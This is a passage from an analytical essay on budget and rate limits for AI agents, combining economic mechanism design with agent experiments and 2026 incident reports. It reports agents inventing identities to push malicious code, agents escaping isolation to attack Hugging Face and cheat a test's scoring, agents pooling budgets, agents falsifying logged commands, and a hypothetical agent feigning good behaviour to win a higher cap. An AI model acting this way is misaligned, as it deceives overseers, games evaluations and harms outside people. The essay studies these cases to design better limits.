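Separate budgets for helpers have the same drawback as separate budgets for weeks, because money can't move from one helper's jobs to another's.

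Ye and Tan recover some of the lost flexibility by returning unspent money to a shared pool. They also suggest holding back a reserve of 10 to 15 per cent. With $1,000, an owner might reserve $100 and give three helpers $300 each. If one finishes after spending $180, the unspent $120 brings the pool to $220, and the other two can draw on it.

They also consider letting helpers request budgets, with caps on how much they can claim. Suppose two helpers need $300 and $700, and a coordinator divides $1,000 in proportion to their requests, which are capped at $800 each. If each helper wants as much as it can get for its own job, both request $800 and receive $500. The cap limits the requests, but the coordinator still can't tell from them which job needs more.

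Over many jobs, the coordinator could instead limit how often each helper may claim a high need, as Jackson and Sonnenschein do with voters' reports. But Escobar and Toikka show that such quotas can fail when needs persist and several parties make claims. In their example, two firms agree that the firm with the lower cost should make each sale. The first firm's cost is low or high, and the second's is medium or very high, with each level equally common. The second firm should therefore sell only when its cost is medium and the first's is high, which happens in a quarter of periods. A quota lets each firm report each of its cost levels half the time.

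Suppose each firm's cost has a 90 per cent chance of staying the same from one period to the next, and the first firm reports honestly. The second can save its medium-cost reports for periods that follow a high-cost report from the first. It then stays within its quota but makes 45 per cent of the sales. Helpers that can see one another's claims could use the same tactic to compete for a shared budget.

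Escobar and Toikka's remedy is a statistical test. It groups periods by both firms' previous reports and checks whether each firm's next reports have the right frequencies. If a firm fails, the mechanism replaces its later reports with random ones that follow the true odds. The designer must know those odds, and an honest firm must be able to pass the test almost every time. If the helpers' own actions could change their future needs, the designer would also have to know how each action changed the odds.

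Persistence is less of a problem for quotas when there is only one agent. Escobar and Toikka cite work by Renault, Solan and Vieille in which a quota on reports is enough because only one side has private information.

### Limits that rise on request

Owners often raise a limit when an agent runs out of money. In Frankel's model, a request for more money is another message, and the owner commits in advance to her response to each one. Suppose she budgets $50,000 for a hundred jobs but grants any request up to $80,000. An extreme spender always requests the full $80,000, so that becomes its budget. If jobs are worth $500 on average, the typical miss rises from $29 to $301 per job.

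Limits based on past use have a similar problem, because the agent can raise its next budget by overspending now. Suppose the agent has no limit in the first month, and the owner sets the second month's exact budget halfway between $500 per job and what the agent spent per job in the first. Each month has many jobs, worth $500 on average. An agent with a bias of $200 that cares equally about both months overspends by $240 per job in the first month, which is more than its bias, and by $120 in the second. The owner's loss per job over the two months totals 0.072, compared with 0.08 if she had set no limit in either month.

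Even an unbiased agent may waste money if next month's cap equals this month's spending. Suppose jobs are worth $400 on average this month and $500 next month. The agent does best to spend $450 per job in both months, wasting $50 on each job now so that it is $50 short on each job next month instead of $100.

Economists call a closely related problem the ratchet effect. If a planner raises a factory's target after a good year, the factory has a reason to produce less than it could. Similarly, if an owner cuts an agent's allowance after a thrifty month, the agent has a reason to spend more. In both cases, whoever sets the terms learns from past behaviour and can't promise not to use what they have learned. Frankel's principal avoids this by fixing the whole rule before the agent acts.

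An owner can still respond to requests if the rule for them is fixed in advance. She could let the agent borrow from next month's budget while keeping the exact two-month total fixed. A constant-bias agent then gains from moving money only when the jobs justify it. She could also commit to granting exactly five increases of a set size in every hundred jobs. If the agent most wants extra money on the jobs where the owner would also want it spent, this quota gives it a reason to save the increases for those jobs. Or she could have someone else check whether a job needs the money.

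Raising limits as a reward for good behaviour is riskier. Frankel notes that in models where the principal cannot commit to a rule, a biased agent may distort its early reports to earn her trust and exploit it later. Suppose an owner caps an agent at $500 per task, then raises the cap to $50,000 after twenty tasks without trouble. If each dollar spent can do at most a dollar of harm, a hostile agent that behaves well for those twenty tasks gives up at most $10,000 of harm and can then do up to $50,000 of harm in the next task.

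Ye and Tan point out that many language-model agents exist only for a single task, so an owner can't discipline them by threatening to cut a later budget. Such an agent also has no reason to build trust for its own benefit, but it might build trust if its aims include what later copies of the same model can do. An owner who can't rule that out should calculate the largest possible loss under the $50,000 cap before promising the increase, and shouldn't treat the twenty good tasks as proof that the higher cap is safe.

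## What do tests and incidents show about limits on AI agents?

Ye and Tan proposed rules for agent limits and also tested limits on working agents. In the largest of their four experiments, two agents worked on 70 programming problems. One wrote the code, and the other ran it against test cases and either approved it or sent it back for another round. Both agents used Google models from 2025.

The agents attempted every problem twice. In one condition, they had at most 50,000 tokens, three rounds and six model calls, and their prompts showed the budget and a running count of what they had used. In the other, they had up to six rounds, no token limit and no information about resources.

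| Average per problem | Without the limits | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Share of problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The limited runs used 90 per cent fewer tokens, but the 50,000-token cap probably never stopped a run. The reported variance gives a standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens for the limited runs. With 70 runs averaging 3,461 tokens, no single run can have used more than about 30,000. The saving must have come from the limits on rounds and calls, the prompts, or some mixture. Ye and Tan changed all of them at once, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

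Token use without the limits was very uneven, with a standard deviation of about 73,000 tokens, or twice the average. A few very long runs must have accounted for much of the total. A token cap alone might have removed most of that excess, but no group of runs had only a token cap.

The agents solved 42 problems without the limits and 37 with them. Ye and Tan report that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to show that the limits did no harm. That p-value is compatible with anything from a gain of about 2 percentage points in the share of problems solved to a loss of about 16. If the five extra solutions were not luck, each took about 436,000 extra tokens. Whether that is too much depends on what a working program is worth to the agent's owner.

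### Shared budgets and time limits

In a second experiment, Ye and Tan had three agents work in sequence to research a topic, analyse the findings and write a report. Each of the 50 topics had a total budget of 100,000 tokens, and each agent had its own limit. The limits never added up to more than the total, which a program can guarantee by checking the sum before the agents start. It has less control over how many tokens they then use. In one trial, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it, because the monitor counted each call's tokens only after the call ended. If the other two agents had been allotted the remaining 60,000 and used all of it, the total would have been 116,000.

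The quality of the reports also varied much less with the limits, but most of that difference came from one failed run without them.

A third experiment gave the model 50 logic puzzles with a time limit on each. With 30 seconds per puzzle and no extended reasoning, the model solved 70 per cent and ran out of time on 26 per cent. With 90 seconds and a medium amount of reasoning, it solved 86 per cent and ran out of time on 10 per cent. If timeouts counted as failures, they made up nearly all of the failures under the 30-second limit.

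Limits can also help an agent finish a task. In the fourth experiment, which used 24 crisis-communication tasks, one agent without limits got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted it, while an agent with limits completed the same task.

Microsoft tested its own system, TokenOps, in 27 trials. The average cost of a run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. Because TokenOps enforces the cap, the second figure mostly shows that enforcement worked. Microsoft says that controlling costs does not reveal whether an answer is right, so these trials do not show whether the agents spent the money well.

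The results from Microsoft and from Ye and Tan are evidence about agents that waste resources, though the samples are small even for that. Neither team set out to test hostile agents.

### Limits in the prompt and limits outside the model

An owner can state a limit in the agent's instructions, or have a separate program count what the agent uses and stop it at the limit. Ye and Tan call these soft and hard enforcement. An agent must know about a limit to take it into account when planning, but only the separate program can enforce the limit whatever the agent does.

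Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, found that a tighter token limit in the prompt can lead to a longer answer. They asked GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step and add up the hours in a week of after-work activities. With no limit, the answer took 258 tokens. When they asked for fewer than 50 tokens, it took 86, and when they asked for fewer than 10, it took 157. All three answers were right, but both of the limited ones exceeded their limits.

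They call this rebound "token elasticity", and they saw it in a second model as well. They attribute it to the model returning to its usual, longer reasoning when it cannot meet a very tight limit. An owner who keeps lowering a stated limit to save money may therefore get a larger bill, which cannot happen with an enforced cap on the total. Suitable limits worked much better. When the model first estimated how many tokens a question needed and then answered with that number in its prompt, token use fell by 67 per cent on average and accuracy by less than 3 per cent. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions more closely.

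Training can help models follow budgets. *BudgetThinker* (2025) describes a method that inserts markers into the model's reasoning to show how much of the budget is left. On a set of mathematics problems, the original model followed stated limits poorly, while the trained one used most of its budget without going far over. Another method, ThinkPrune, kept to limits better than the original model but often stopped well short of them, which can hurt accuracy on hard problems. A developer who trains a model to be brief may therefore give it a bias toward stopping too early, which a ceiling cannot correct.

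*SelfBudgeter* (2025) describes a model that learns to set its own token budget for each question and keep to it. This uses the model's information about how hard the question is, which is the reason for delegating. But a budget that the agent sets for itself does not protect the owner from an agent that tends toward long answers.

Knowing the limit also seems to matter when agents use tools. Ye and Tan cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, *Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, which found that simply allowing agents more tool calls did not improve their performance. The agents did better with BATS, a method that makes them aware of their budget. That fits the theory's assumption that the agent knows the cap and plans for it. The owner should tell the agent about the limit and also enforce it from outside.

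### A few harmful actions among many harmless ones

Nothing harmful happened in these experiments, so they cannot show how much harm a limit would prevent. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 allow a rough check.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. One agent took most of these actions in a sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, and it invented identities to press for the code's approval. A project maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm from the actions.

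A cap on the number of actions would have done little here. An exercise like this takes many steps, so a cap low enough to stop a few harmful actions would also stop the exercise. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. An owner with the same aim could allow downloads and set the limit on outgoing messages and uploads to zero. AISI is now building finer network controls into these exercises.

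A limit on each run would also not have covered what one run left for the next. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Each later agent would have started with a fresh allowance as well as those accounts.

Rate limits are supposed to give an owner time to notice a problem. In this case the unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual traffic. The team contained it within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time, so slowing the agent down might just have delayed the discovery.

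The rate of 10 runs in 122 is weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had switched off some of the models' safety filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In several runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules.

### Twelve hundred agents with separate limits

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, some of which had received impossible tasks by mistake. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later examined the agents' messages and records. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR estimates that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main motive seems to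 have been to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat.

In about five days, 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or roughly 58 each. A cap of 100 messages per agent would have restrained only the most active agents and allowed 120,000 messages in total. Similarly, a spending cap of $100 per agent would have let them spend $120,000 between them.

The conservation rule would not have helped either, because it covers only helpers that an agent starts, and these agents were separate participants in the same test. To limit them together, OpenAI would have needed one shared count for the whole test. Even then, a total large enough for tens of thousands of agents to do their assigned work would have left plenty of room for 700 of them to carry out an attack.

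The agents' risks were also correlated. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. An owner who assumed that each agent had an independent 1 per cent chance of turning harmful would have expected about five to do so. An owner who runs many copies of the same model that can communicate should plan for most of them to misbehave together.

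The agents also got around their separate budgets. Some organising agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that risked failing their own tasks. Those agents had little to lose, so a nearly exhausted budget did not make them harmless. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that an early organiser passed its work to an agent with the same task and a larger budget. Two agents capped at six calls each can still share a side project that needs 12.

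Here some agents gave up their own chance of success to help others. Frankel's model has only one agent, so it cannot represent this behaviour.

Counting the agents' actions would also have been a problem. The agents left their messages in a shared store of software packages, using only the permissions they needed to install software, so a count of emails or chat messages would have missed them. Some agents also learned to make their records show one command while they ran another. METR found signs of this in about 7 per cent of the records it examined, all of it in small trials. If an owner deducts a different amount for each kind of action and relies on those records, she could deduct the amount for the wrong action. She needs to count actions at a point the agent can't alter, such as the network connection.

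METR's figures are estimates. It relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and it says that those systems were often unreliable.

### The $47,000 loop

The best-known story about an agent without a spending cap has much weaker evidence. In it, two of four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the owners found out from a $47,000 bill. Ye and Tan open their paper with the story, and Goryachev (2026), in *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days*, calls it "a real documented incident".

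Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* says the story first appeared on Medium and that Tech Startups picked it up in November 2025. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) identifies the owner as GetOnStack, a company that was developing a product to prevent such failures, and warns that the account is partly promotional. Both versions give weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658, not $47,000. Because the story also seems to rest on the word of a company with something to sell, it is best treated as unverified.

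If something like it did happen, a spending cap is the right remedy, because the harm was the spending itself. Based on the weekly figures, a cap of $1,000 a week would have held the four-week total to $3,018. A cap of $50 per conversation would have stopped the loop soon after it started, at a cost of about $50. Anhaia suggests that this would have happened in the first week, but a loop that ran for eleven days and ended in the fourth week cannot have begun in the first.

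A spending cap can't stop an agent until the meter records that the cap has been reached. In *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that a built-in cap took effect after four days instead of the ten minutes he expected. He puts his loss at about €26. Nobody seems to have confirmed the report, but any slow meter can allow overspending. An agent that spends $6 an hour can overshoot its cap by $1 during a ten-minute delay and by $576 during a four-day one.

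### An experiment on budgets and bias

None of the experiments described above gave agents different biases and then put them under the same budget, so they don't show whether Frankel's central prediction, that such agents will act alike, holds for AI agents.

A researcher could test it with a simulated version of the cloud-computing example. The agent would get ten jobs at a time, each worth between $0 and $1,000, and could spend up to $1,000 on each. It would have to work out each job's value from logs the researcher had written, so she would know the true values. She would give each of several agents a different tendency and run them all on the same jobs under the same four rules.

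The table gives the approximate surplus shares the theory predicts if the agents see all ten jobs first. The agent in the last row prefers to spend $500 on every job, but if the amounts have to differ, it prefers to spend more on the better jobs.

| Agent's tendency | Free spending | At most $5,000 | Exactly $5,000 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspends by $200 a job | 58% | 58% | 90% | 82% |
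| None | 100% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| Overspends by $200 a job | 58% | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Prefers $500 for every job | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82% |

The free-spending runs would show whether the researcher had induced the tendencies she intended. She would need to check the spending on each job as well as the total, because an instruction to "keep costs down" could produce different tendencies that lead to the same total. Suppose two jobs are worth $300 and $700. An agent that spends $200 less than each job is worth and an agent that spends 60 per cent of each job's worth both spend $600 in total. With an exact budget of $1,000, the first agent spends $300 and $700, as the owner would, but the second spends $380 and $620.

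She should therefore measure how much an agent's spending rises when a job is worth a dollar more. Under the exact budget, it should rise by a dollar for every agent with a constant bias, but it would rise by only 60 cents for the agent that cuts every purchase by the same percentage.

To show that agents act alike, she needs more than a statistically insignificant difference. She could decide beforehand to count slopes within 0.1 of each other as the same. If an agent's spending on a given job varies by about $100 from run to run, she would need about 23 batches of ten jobs for each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming that two agents with equal slopes are within that margin.

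A researcher could test each budget as a statement in the prompt, as a limit enforced from outside the agent, and as both, which would separate effects that Ye and Tan's experiments combined. She could induce the biases through instructions or training. Instructions are easier, but an agent may treat an order to overspend differently from a habit it acquired in training. Training better matches what owners face, since they rarely write the bias into the agent's instructions.
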